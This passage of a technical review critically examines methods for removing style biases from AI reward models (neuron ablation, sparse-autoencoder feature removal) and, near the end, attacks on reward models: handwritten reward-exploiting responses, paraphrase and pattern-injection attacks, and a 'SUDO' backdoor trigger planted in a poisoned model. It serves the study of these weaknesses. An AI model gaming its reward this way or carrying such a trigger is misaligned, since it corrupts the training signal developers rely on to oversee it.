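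A neuron can also correlate with a bias without affecting the score, in which case silencing it changes nothing. Other neurons may track something useful that accompanies length, such as the number of reasoning steps in a solution, and silencing those makes the reward model worse. CIRM pools responses to different prompts when it computes correlations, which makes such confusions likely. For example, RewardBench includes many requests that a model should refuse, and refusals tend to be short. A neuron that detects refusals could therefore rank among the strongest "length" neurons, although the reward model needs it to judge safety. Contrastive pairs would largely avoid this problem.

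CIRM takes its selection rule from Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, who looked for neurons specific to a language such as German or Japanese. They ranked neurons by how well each one distinguished texts in the target language, took the top and bottom 1,000, and set each to its median value on texts in that language. This switches the language on, whereas CIRM holds a feature at a typical level. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, the target language appeared in 12.3 percent of generated texts before the intervention and 92.7 percent after, averaged over six languages. The intervention was needed to show that neurons chosen by correlation could control the output.

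Silencing thousands of neurons may change the scores whatever those neurons do, so an intervention also needs a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared each set of neurons they ablated in language models with a random set of the same size and type. They also checked whether ablating the neurons found for one task hurt that task more than ablating the neurons found for another. Shinoda and colleagues report neither comparison, so even where CIRM helps, we can't tell whether the improvement depends on silencing these particular neurons.

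Li and Subramani's results also suggest why silencing a fixed list of neurons might do little to reduce a bias. They identified the most important tenth of MLP neurons separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets made up only about 4 percent of a typical set. The tasks were short, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, so the figure may not hold for reward models. But if different neurons carry the length signal on different responses, a single list will miss most of them.

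### Results on reward-model benchmarks

Shinoda and colleagues tested CIRM on the RewardBench pairs they had not used for selection or tuning. For each feature, they split the pairs by whether the better response had more or less of it. A reward model biased toward longer responses should do worse when the better response is shorter. FsfairX ranked 95.14 percent of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and 77.93 percent when it was shorter.

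CIRM raised these figures to 95.25 and 78.02 percent. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 1,210 pairs in which the better response is shorter, so the gain there is one pair. GRM also gained one pair in that group, from 89.34 to 89.42 percent.

Subtracting one point for every 1,000 characters, a much cruder correction than CIRM, helped FsfairX far more. It raised accuracy on the same pairs to 85.12 percent, a gain of about 87 pairs. Accuracy fell to 93.45 percent when the better response was longer, but FsfairX's overall score rose from 86.68 to 89.67, compared with 86.80 under CIRM. On GRM, which had little length bias to begin with, the penalty and CIRM both reached an overall score of 89.13.

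The changes for the other features are just as small. When the better response had less word overlap or fewer exclamation marks, neither model ranked more than two additional pairs correctly. For bold text, the percentages are consistent with a group of only three pairs, which is too few for a meaningful test. When the better response had fewer paragraphs, CIRM lowered accuracy from 90.68 to 89.61 percent for GRM and from 75.63 to 74.91 percent for FsfairX. These losses amount to three and two pairs, respectively, so they are weak evidence of harm. But the claim that CIRM improves some groups without hurting others depends on differences of the same size.

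Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions for different features interfere with one another. They tested the method with each feature left out in turn, but reported the results only for policies trained on the corrected labels, so the test doesn't show which neurons caused the losses on paragraphs.

RM-Bench, another benchmark, shows the effect of style more clearly. On its Easy split the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on its Hard split the wrong one does. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both, so the difference in accuracy roughly measures how much style affects its scores. Besides the length penalty, the researchers compared CIRM with a regression method, which estimates the part of the score that depends on length and subtracts it.

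| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.68 | 45.68 | 41.00 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.18 | 47.59 | 38.59 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.00 | 51.25 | 32.75 |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.52 | 66.96 | 2.56 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 49.82 | 38.61 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 88.95 | 49.04 | 39.91 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.39 | 59.55 | 22.84 |
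| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.64 | 80.07 | −20.43 |

CIRM closed about 2.4 points of GRM's 41-point gap and slightly widened FsfairX's. The length corrections closed much more but lost accuracy on the Easy split. The regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became better at judging pairs when the wrong response was the stylish one. FsfairX's overall accuracy barely changed (71.28 percent against 71.33) because one kind of error had replaced another.

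CIRM avoids these losses on the Easy split, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but it changes the scores so little that it could hardly lower them much anywhere. Despite its losses, the length penalty raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.0 point for GRM and 1.7 for FsfairX, while CIRM raised GRM's by 0.6 and lowered FsfairX's by 0.1.

The best evidence that CIRM reduces bias comes from a larger sample. The researchers had each reward model score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With GRM, the higher-scoring response was the longer one in 54.85 percent of pairs before CIRM and 51.71 percent after. The share in which it had more paragraphs fell from 55.88 to 52.14 percent, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks fell from 67.61 to 61.90 percent. The figure for bold text hardly changed, and the figure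 for overlap rose by half a point. With so many prompts, falls of three to six points are unlikely to be due to chance. But with FsfairX, the figures rose slightly for every feature except overlap, including a rise from 67.13 to 68.27 percent for bold text.

These shares have no obvious correct value, since the better response may often be the longer one. Still, it is hard to call FsfairX debiased when its choices became no less biased. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM silenced too few of FsfairX's neurons. They may be right, but the search could have chosen larger sets and didn't. It probably favoured whichever combination ranked the 500 examples most accurately. If so, the larger sets it tried may have included neurons that FsfairX needed to rank responses well. Trying more values of k and plotting bias and accuracy for each would help settle this.

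The researchers acknowledge that tuning on a small set risks overfitting, that they chose the five features in advance, and that the method may work less well when a bias signal is spread across many neurons. They also trained policies on CIRM's labels, and the results were more encouraging on some measures.

### Where the bias neurons are

Most of the neurons that correlate strongly with a surface feature are in the early layers of both models. The main exception is the neurons for word overlap in FsfairX, and Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to summarisation data in its training. The neurons for length are mostly coordinates of query vectors, while those for the other features are often in the part of the MLP that expands the hidden state. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that reward models pick up these features through shallow processing. *SteerRM* also finds style features mainly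 in early layers.

This is compatible with Nadaf's finding that the last sublayers write most of the score, since late layers can turn an early signal into reward. But silencing early neurons may be less effective. After CIRM silences an early neuron that tracks response length, attention heads at the final token can still read the earlier positions at every later layer, so the network could recover the length at many points.

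### Side effects in models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, June 2026) reports much larger effects from silencing neurons, although it concerns broad training objectives rather than surface features. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from six language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2. From each, they trained a helpful model, a harmless model and a mixed one, using three random seeds for each type.

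In each reward model, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest average activation on the data for that model's objective, then set those neurons to zero. Silencing the harmlessness neurons in the harmless models lowered accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Silencing the helpfulness neurons in the helpful models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5. They infer that the neurons promote one objective and inhibit the other.

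Their detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that ablation pushed the models towards guessing. XSTest, a set of safety prompts, mixes requests that a model should refuse with others that merely sound dangerous. The harmless models nearly always ranked the refusal higher, so they were right on 98.67 percent of the first kind and 5.76 percent of the second. After ablation they were right on 71.18 and 32.83 percent, both closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing. RewardBench, where each test compares two responses, shows the same pattern. The helpful and harmless models each have an average accuracy on its 17 subsets, and ablation moved 33 of these 34 averages closer to 50 percent. The other went from 49.40 to 50.90 percent.

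A reward model whose preferences merely became weaker would also show this pattern, losing accuracy where its preference had been right and gaining accuracy where it had been wrong, even if no neuron inhibited the other objective. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that ablation pushed the scores of preferred and rejected responses closer to zero, which fits this explanation. An apparent improvement on a bias test could arise in the same way. If a reward model wrongly prefers the longer response in most test pairs, adding noise to its scores will reduce the error.

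On HH-RLHF, ablating the selected neurons had a larger effect than ablating a random control set drawn uniformly from the whole network. But the selected neurons are mostly in late layers, and the selection method favors unusually active ones, so a fairer control would match them on layer and activity. The effect also varied widely between models. Ablation lowered the harmless SmolLM2-1.7B's average accuracy on safety tasks by 24.46 points but raised GPT-2 Large's by 0.17.

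The experiment on the mixed models gives more direct evidence about side effects. Many neurons ranked highly for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Silencing these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' scores by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Silencing the neurons selected for only one objective lowered either score by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was larger, but at the reported overlap of about 50 percent, it would be only about twice the size of each single-objective group, which is too little to explain the difference.

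They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the helpful or the harmless model into the mixed one. On safety tasks, the two sources tended to shift accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score was close to zero. The same neurons can therefore serve conflicting purposes, at least on safety tasks, and fixing their activations at any constant value removes both contributions. CIRM could have the same problem if the neurons that respond most strongly to length also help the reward model recognise a complete answer.

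### Zero, mean or median?

The two studies disagree about what value to give a silenced neuron. Shinoda and colleagues found that medians gave better benchmark results than zeros, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova preferred zeros because using the mean gave erratic results. Shinoda and colleagues were trying to repair the reward model, which should leave the rest of it working, and they judged the options by accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova wanted a stable measure of how much a set of neurons matters, and some extra damage is acceptable for that purpose.

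They also silenced different kinds of neuron. A query coordinate may normally be far from zero, so setting it to zero can make an attention head attend to the wrong positions. Setting it to its median keeps it at an ordinary value. For a neuron that is usually inactive, the choice between zero and the median makes less difference. If its value is 0 on 90 of 100 responses and 10 on the rest, its median is 0, so median ablation is the same as zero ablation, while its mean is 1, a value it never takes.

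*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the usual argument for mean ablation, which is that it removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons for their high average activation, so zeroing them also removes a large constant contribution. If a neuron's activation varies between 4.8 and 5.2, zeroing it changes the activation by about 5, even though the activation differs by at most 0.4 between responses. Losing the constant part may disrupt later layers, and this may cause some of the measured damage.

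No replacement value was consistently best in experiments on other networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, so more of the network had to stay intact to preserve performance. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, silenced random attention neurons in several models. Most, but not all, of these neurons had activations centred near zero. With half of its attention neurons silenced, the language model Mistral 7B predicted 48.0 percent of tokens correctly using zeros, 49.7 percent using means and 51.3 percent using each neuron's most common value. In RoBERTa, an older language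 model, zeros did best once 90 percent of the neurons were silenced.

These differences are small compared with those in Tanwar and Atanasova's comparison. Li and Subramani also repeated their experiments with both zero ablation and mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. For MLP neurons, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. It would be surprising if means were inherently unstable only in reward models.

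Some of Tanwar and Atanasova's figures suggest a fault in the test. A reward model that has lost all useful information should rank about half of the pairs correctly, but the mixed SmolLM2-360M averaged 6.69 percent on HH-RLHF after mean ablation. If it really ranked the other 93 percent in reverse, flipping the sign of its scores would make it far more accurate than any of the original models, none of which averaged above 75 percent. Deleting information can't produce that gain. The harmless GPT-2 Large averaged 79.38 percent after mean ablation, up from about 72 percent before it.

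Two faults could produce such numbers. If ablation gave many pairs tied scores and the test counted ties as errors, accuracy would fall far below 50 percent. If the code computed separate means for preferred and rejected responses, it would accidentally add the label to the input, which would shift every score gap in the same direction and could push accuracy close to 0 or 100 percent. Nobody has confirmed either explanation, but the comparison is not good evidence against means or medians until someone repeats it with one fixed value per neuron for both responses and counts ties separately.

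*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any replacement value, even a well-chosen constant, puts a network into a state it would almost never reach by itself. Each of the 21,500 medians that CIRM inserts into GRM is a typical value for its neuron, but probably no real response produces all of them at once.

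## Does removing style features found by sparse autoencoders help?

Silencing neurons to remove a bias can also damage other judgments, and features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be more specific. *SteerRM* (March 2026) uses these features to reduce format bias, the tendency to score an answer higher because it contains Markdown (the markup behind bold text, headings and bullet points). On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the method raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. CIRM had a much smaller effect on the two models it was tried on. But SteerRM changes the network in two ways at once, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

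### How SteerRM works

The first step is to build contrastive pairs. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a question, an answer in Markdown, and a plain version of the answer that was supposed to drop the markup and keep every word. After filtering, the researchers had 500 pairs, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. They checked 50 by hand and found no change in meaning, but in the example they print, the plain version is missing the words of the heading "Planning Tips" as well as the markup.

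The reward model then reads both versions, and an SAE for each layer turns the hidden state at every token into feature activations. The researchers average each feature's activation over the tokens and subtract the plain average from the Markdown one, which gives 500 differences per feature. Let m_j be the mean of these differences for feature j and v_j their variance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features and layers. The strength–stability score is

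score_j = m_j / (v_j + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with m = 0.8 and v = 0.2 scores about 4, and one with m = 1 and v = 0.8 scores about 1.25. The formula therefore favours a feature that responds steadily to Markdown over one that responds more strongly but erratically.

Taken literally, the formula can also give high scores to features that hardly respond. If some features are less active on Markdown, the smallest mean is negative, and rescaling turns a mean of zero into a positive number. A nearly inactive feature then has a moderate m and a v close to 0, so its score can be very large. The researchers drop features whose original mean isn't positive, but this doesn't exclude one that was faintly active on a few Markdown answers. The features they describe do respond to markup, so their code may avoid the problem. Still, the ranking could depend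 heavily on δ, and they don't give its value.

They select the ten highest-scoring features from layers 0 to 9. The selection doesn't depend on the reward, so a selected feature may not affect any reward score.

When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM edits each layer that contains a selected feature, typically three to five layers in all. It encodes the hidden state h, sets the selected features to zero, decodes the rest and puts the result in place of h. If S is the set of selected features in that layer, the new state is

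h′ = b_dec + Σ_{i∉S} f_i d_i,

where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction and b_dec is the decoder's constant. This requires no training and adds 10 to 15 percent to the cost of scoring.

The edit skips special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. Llama reward models usually compute the score at one of these tokens. If these six do, the edit affects the score only through attention heads that carry information from the edited positions to that token.

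### Results on six reward models

All six models are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their accuracy before and after the edit. On the Normal split, the two responses have the same style.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
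| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

If an edit removed only a bonus for style, accuracy would fall on Easy, rise on Hard and stay the same on Normal, where the bonus cancels out. SteerRM's results are close to this, with average changes of −5.1 points on Easy, +7.3 on Hard and −1.0 on Normal. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank by about 30 percent, from 41.9 to 29.5 points.

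Noise in the scores can't explain most of these gains. It pushes accuracy towards 50 percent, which could produce similar changes on Easy and Hard, but four of the models ended well above 50 percent on Hard. Noise would also have lowered accuracy on Normal. Tulu lost 5.5 points on Easy, which is 13 percent of its lead over guessing. Losing the same share on Normal would have meant a drop of about 3 points, but the actual drop was 0.2.

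QRM and URM are built on versions of Skywork, so the six models aren't six independent tests. The paper also reports a single figure for each model without error bars, so small changes such as Base-RM's 0.7-point loss in average accuracy may mean little.

It's less clear that the gains come from removing a bias towards Markdown. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*, RM-Bench has each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The responses in a Hard pair can therefore differ in style by Markdown alone, by level of detail alone (with no Markdown in either), or by both. SteerRM's results pool all three kinds of pair, so we can't tell whether accuracy rose most where Markdown was the only difference.

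Accuracy on Hard can rise a lot without a correction for Markdown. Wang and colleagues estimated how each pair in a training set affected a reward model's errors on the three splits. They then reweighted the pairs to increase errors on Easy and reduce them on Hard, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. Pairs in which the preferred response was longer tended to get less weight. Among pairs of similar length, the weights were almost unrelated to bullet points, headings or numbered lists.

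### The comparison with direct suppression

The researchers argue that SAE features are necessary because a simpler edit failed. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions, then subtracted that average from the hidden states of every response. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, depending on the model. They attribute the drop to entanglement, meaning that the average difference includes signs of quality as well as format.

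The simpler edit also doesn't ablate anything. It subtracts the same vector from a Markdown response and a plain one, so the difference between them remains. This would leave every score gap unchanged if the network were linear. In a real network, it moves the activations of plain responses into a region where no ordinary text lies, and later layers may behave unpredictably.

The subtraction may also have been far too strong. A difference that arises in layer 0 persists in the residual stream, so the averages for later layers include it too. If the researchers subtracted the averages at all ten layers, they could have removed that difference up to ten times. Skywork's results look like an overcorrection. Its accuracy was 20.8 percent on Easy and 81.5 percent on Hard, so it now usually scored the plainer response higher, whether or not that response was correct. QRM's accuracy was between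 46 and 50 percent on every split, which looks more like chance.

Projecting out the direction, as Fein and colleagues do at the reward head, would have been a fairer comparison. The failure of direct subtraction doesn't show that an SAE is necessary.

### Other models and another bias

The researchers also removed the ten features found in Skywork from the other five models. This worked well on URM, where accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard became 72.7, 72.6 and 67.9 percent. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 30.2 points to 4.8. When they removed features selected on URM itself, the gap was 17.3 points. Tulu's accuracy rose by 28.4 points on Hard but fell by 10.4 on Normal, and its average fell by 6.5. Style can't explain the loss on Normal, so the edit must have made Tulu worse at judging content. Base-RM gained only 1.3 points on Hard and lost 13.1 on Easy.

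The researchers conclude that the architecture determines how reward models encode format. A simpler explanation is that all six models were trained from the same pretrained Llama weights, and further training may have changed the early layers very little. Testing a model with the same architecture but trained from a different random initialization would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that the mixed results suggest the models use the shared features differently.

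The procedure also raised accuracy on Hard for a Gemma 2 reward model with 2 billion parameters, from 39.1 to 44.8 percent, so it isn't limited to Llama. For this test, the researchers used a published set of SAEs for Gemma and selected new features. Accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6 to 83.3 percent, and accuracy on Normal hardly changed.

The second bias they tested was politeness. They took 200 plain-text pairs on mathematics and code from RM-Bench and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. After the researchers found and removed ten politeness features with the same procedure, accuracy rose to 66.0 percent. These changes are small: a net loss of nine pairs, then a net gain of ten. They also didn't run the edited model on the original pairs, so some of the recovery could be a general gain in accuracy unrelated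 to politeness.

### Are format features really in the early layers?

The search for format features covered only the first ten of the models' 32 layers. Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, with a similar pattern in every Llama model. The researchers conclude that reward models encode format as a surface signal near the start of the network, but their search couldn't have found format features in the last 22 layers.

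The search stopped at layer 9 because the SAEs, which their developers had trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed hidden states poorly above that layer. The researchers suggest that reward training had changed the upper layers. But they also found that the reconstruction error and the number of active features closely matched those on the original model, so reward training is probably not the main cause. Some of the increase in error may only reflect scale, since hidden states in Llama models grow with depth and the researchers don't mention correcting for this.

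It's still plausible that the network detects Markdown early. Recognising a double asterisk takes hardly any context, and one feature in layer 0 responds to double asterisks even when they don't mark bold text. CIRM's search covered the whole network and also found most style neurons in early layers. But a reward model might combine headings and bullet points into a broader signal for "well organised", most likely in the middle layers, which SteerRM didn't search. Nadaf estimates that training SAEs for the remaining 22 layers of one reward model would take one to three weeks on a single processor.

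### The reconstruction confound

If ε is again the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild, SteerRM changes h by

h′ − h = −Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i − ε.

The first term removes the selected features. The second deletes everything the SAE failed to capture, whether or not it relates to format. The researchers could have avoided this by subtracting only the selected features from h. They decoded the whole state instead to keep it within the range of states that the SAE can represent.

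The second term isn't negligible. On real user queries, replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction, without removing any features, changed Skywork's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Nadaf's Skywork pairs had average score gaps of 4 to 10 points, so a shift of this size could reverse the ranking in close cases. SteerRM also edits several layers, so the errors may accumulate.

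A shift that is the same for both responses doesn't change which one scores higher. But suppose the SAE reconstructs markup less accurately than ordinary prose. If reconstruction lowers a Markdown response's score by 1.0 point and a plain one's by 0.4, the Markdown response loses 0.6 points relative to the plain one before SteerRM removes any features. Accuracy would then fall on Easy, rise on Hard and barely change on Normal, which is the pattern SteerRM produced.

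The researchers didn't run a reconstruction-only control on RM-Bench. They measured how reconstruction alone shifts scores on the user queries, where no response was marked as better, so we don't know how it affects accuracy on any of RM-Bench's three splits. They also didn't try removing random features.

Their experiments with fewer pairs provide some indirect evidence. When they selected Skywork's features using 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features were the same. The edit then changed accuracy by −0.9 points on Easy, +0.2 on Normal and +1.4 on Hard, compared with −5.0, −0.8 and +9.2 when they used 500 pairs. Both edits included reconstruction, so reconstruction doesn't always produce a large gain on Hard. If both sets of features covered the same layers, the difference would have to come from the features. But the researchers don't say which layers each set covered, and each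 additional layer adds another reconstruction.

With 50 pairs, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on Easy and 4.6 on Normal and rose by only 0.8 on Hard. The researchers say performance is comparable to the standard version with at least 100 pairs. This is true of average accuracy but not of the gain on Hard, which is the reason for using the method.

Other experiments with Skywork suggest that the choice of features matters. As the researchers increased the number of removed features from 5 to 50, accuracy on the three splits became more similar, while accuracy on Normal stayed between 74.0 and 74.9 percent. When they selected features using 500 pairs from RM-Bench, accuracy on Hard rose by 13.2 points, but they tested the edit on the same benchmark. In both experiments, changing the list of features may again have changed the layers involved.

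Reconstruction may reduce accuracy in other reward models too. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a method that suppresses features and keeps the reconstruction lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. A method that did not change the hidden state kept accuracy at 83.0 percent. Suppressing features may have caused part of the first method's drop.

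*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) achieved gains similar to SteerRM's without reconstruction. It used an encoder similar to an SAE to find directions for length, confidence and other attributes, then edited only the reward head. Accuracy on the Hard split rose by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models. This makes it more plausible that SteerRM's gains come from removing style information, but the models and edits differ too much to be sure.

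Three more runs on RM-Bench would largely settle whether removing the selected features caused the gain on Hard. The first would reconstruct the same layers without removing any features. The second would remove ten equally active features chosen at random from those layers. The third would subtract the selected features but keep ε. If the third run reproduced the gain and the other two didn't, removing the selected features would be the cause.

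### Building the features into the reward model

Another way to avoid the confound is to make the SAE part of the reward model from the start, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues did in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). They call the result SARM. They first trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model reading web text. Then they discarded the decoder and the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder, and attached the reward head to the features:

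r = Σ_i w_i f_i.

They trained the weights w_i and the remaining layers of the language model on ordinary preference pairs. The score is exactly a sum over features, so there is no reconstruction error and no later layer that an edit could affect. Setting w_i to zero removes feature i's contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

The features' meanings are less certain. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it, and nothing in the training objective preserved what each feature originally represented. They had GPT-4o describe the finished model's features from texts that activated them. One feature with a weight of −0.000877 responds to advice on hacking and credit-card theft, which a reward model should penalise. Another, with a weight of +0.000706, is labelled "ethical considerations", but the first text listed for it is an invitation to ask any other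 questions. A feature labelled "guidance and support" also has a positive weight and responds to similar closing phrases. SARM may therefore reward polite endings, a kind of spurious reward that its readable features should help researchers find.

To test whether they could control SARM's preferences, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Multiplying a weight changes the score wherever its feature is active, so the result shows that the feature was active mainly on the preferred safety responses. But the other scores combined the rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so a rise among the rejected safety responses could have gone unnoticed. Zhang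 and colleagues report no change in accuracy from this edit.

Adding the SAE didn't make the reward model noticeably worse. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model of about 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped beyond adding capacity. The layer the features came from mattered much more. A smaller SARM built on a 28-layer model scored 36.2 with features from layer 7, 62.5 with layer 14 and 64.2 with layer 21. Early layers may be enough to detect Markdown, but they contain too little information to judge a response well.

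Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench to label features and select the safety feature, but they didn't measure style bias. A simple test would be to run SteerRM's 500 pairs through SARM before and after setting the weights of the features that respond to markup to zero, and compare accuracy on the three splits. Any change would come from those features alone.

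## Can the features that adversarial responses exploit be found and removed?

An adversarial response is one that somebody built to get an undeserved score from a reward model, often by trying many edits and keeping whichever worked. Adversarial responses are a harder test of a repair than the long answers and bold text in ordinary responses, because the attacker can look for another weakness once the first is gone.

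### An early search for features to exploit

Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for exploitable features in an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was a version of the older language model GPT-J, trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers. Earlier, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had trained autoencoders on small Pythia language models after RLHF, not on a separate reward model, and concluded that the results did not give a clear picture of the reward.

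Riggs started from the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest score gaps. Ablating 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too long, so he first estimated each feature's effect from the gradient of the score:

r(without feature j) − r ≈ −f_j · ∂r/∂f_j,

where f_j is the feature's activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit lowers the score by 0.6 points, removing it should raise the score by about 1.2. This estimate is called attribution patching. Riggs then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and measured the real change.

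One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". In one pair of responses, removing it raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other's unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. Other features lowered the score for repeated text or for parts of a web address. One feature that raised the score responded to "No problem!", but only after "Thank you".

To check his reading of the features, Riggs wrote short responses that should exploit them. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score, although the phrase adds no information. In conversations about simple facts, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, responses also scored higher when they told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake. Riggs also used the features to write a "jailbreak" by hand, a response that gets a high reward without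 deserving it.

Ablation reduced these undeserved gains but rarely removed them. Riggs ablated four features related to the thank-you phrase, and the score returned to that of the plain answer in only two of the versions he tried. Ablating the five strongest web-address features still left a made-up address scoring below an irrelevant fact about Paris. An SAE can split one concept among many features, and an added phrase also changes the punctuation and length, so a few features may account for only part of its effect. However, two features explained most of the penalty for repetition. On average across several questions, ablating them had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated responses.

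A commenter objected that the features looked very superficial. A feature that lowers the reward for web addresses captures little of what people want, so either SAEs can find only simple features or the reward model was itself crude. Riggs thought the model was crude and that a more capable one would have fewer such problems.

Another commenter's counts of the training data support him on web addresses. Among pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. If a reward model could use only the presence of "https://" to score these pairs, a penalty of log(940/199), or about 1.55 points, would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. We would therefore expect training to produce a penalty for web addresses. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 rejected and 165 preferred, which would justify a penalty of only 0.33 points. The 1.2-point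 effect is much larger, but it may not be typical, because Riggs looked at the examples where the feature mattered most.

The same commenter suggested that the reward model might score realistic responses more sensibly than these handwritten ones. If so, the exploits are weaker evidence of how the model scores ordinary answers than of how it scores unfamiliar text. A third commenter asked whether SAEs were needed, since developers already find spurious features by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs replied that the features also reveal unintended changes, such as a full stop lost while shortening an answer, but he didn't compare the two approaches.

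### Three ways to reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML 2026) describes a more systematic attempt to find and remove the features that attacks exploit. The researchers call a reward model unstable on a pair if it ranks the two responses correctly but reverses the ranking after an edit that shouldn't change which response people prefer. They tested two newer Skywork models, Skywork-V2-Llama (built on Llama 3.1 8B) and Skywork-V2-Qwen (built on Qwen3 4B), as well as a safety-trained model called Beaver-7B and a deliberately poisoned model. They attacked only pairs that the model had ranked correctly.

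- **Paraphrase.** The gradient of the score gap identifies the five words or word pieces in each response that affect it most. GPT-4o rewrites the text at those places while trying to keep the meaning. The procedure repeats up to 15 times and stops as soon as the ranking reverses.
- **Pattern injection.** The researchers append a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. They try five pairs of phrases in order and stop at the first that works.
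- **Backdoor trigger.** A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in a network through its training data and that a particular input sets off. A tenth of the poisoned model's training examples taught it to reverse its preferences when the word "SUDO" appears. To set it off, the researchers add that word to the end of the prompt and leave both responses alone.

On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, paraphrasing reversed 31 to 53 percent of the correct rankings, depending on the model. Pattern injection reversed 27 to 76 percent, with Beaver-7B the most vulnerable. The trigger reversed 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct rankings.

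The first two figures may overstate the instability, because the researchers don't report asking people whether they still preferred the same response after the edits. In one pair, the preferred response to someone who drinks to feel better begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which is more flippant. A reader might also reasonably mark down an answer that warns of its own unreliability. Pattern injection always adds both phrases, so we don't know how often the endorsement alone would have worked, and the endorsement is the phrase a policy could use to raise its own reward.

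The researchers repeated the experiments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but those results are harder to interpret. Skywork-V2-Llama ranked only 28.4 percent of the pairs correctly before any attack, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The labels may partly explain this, because the researchers treated a generated answer as wrong if it scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers.

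### Finding the unstable features

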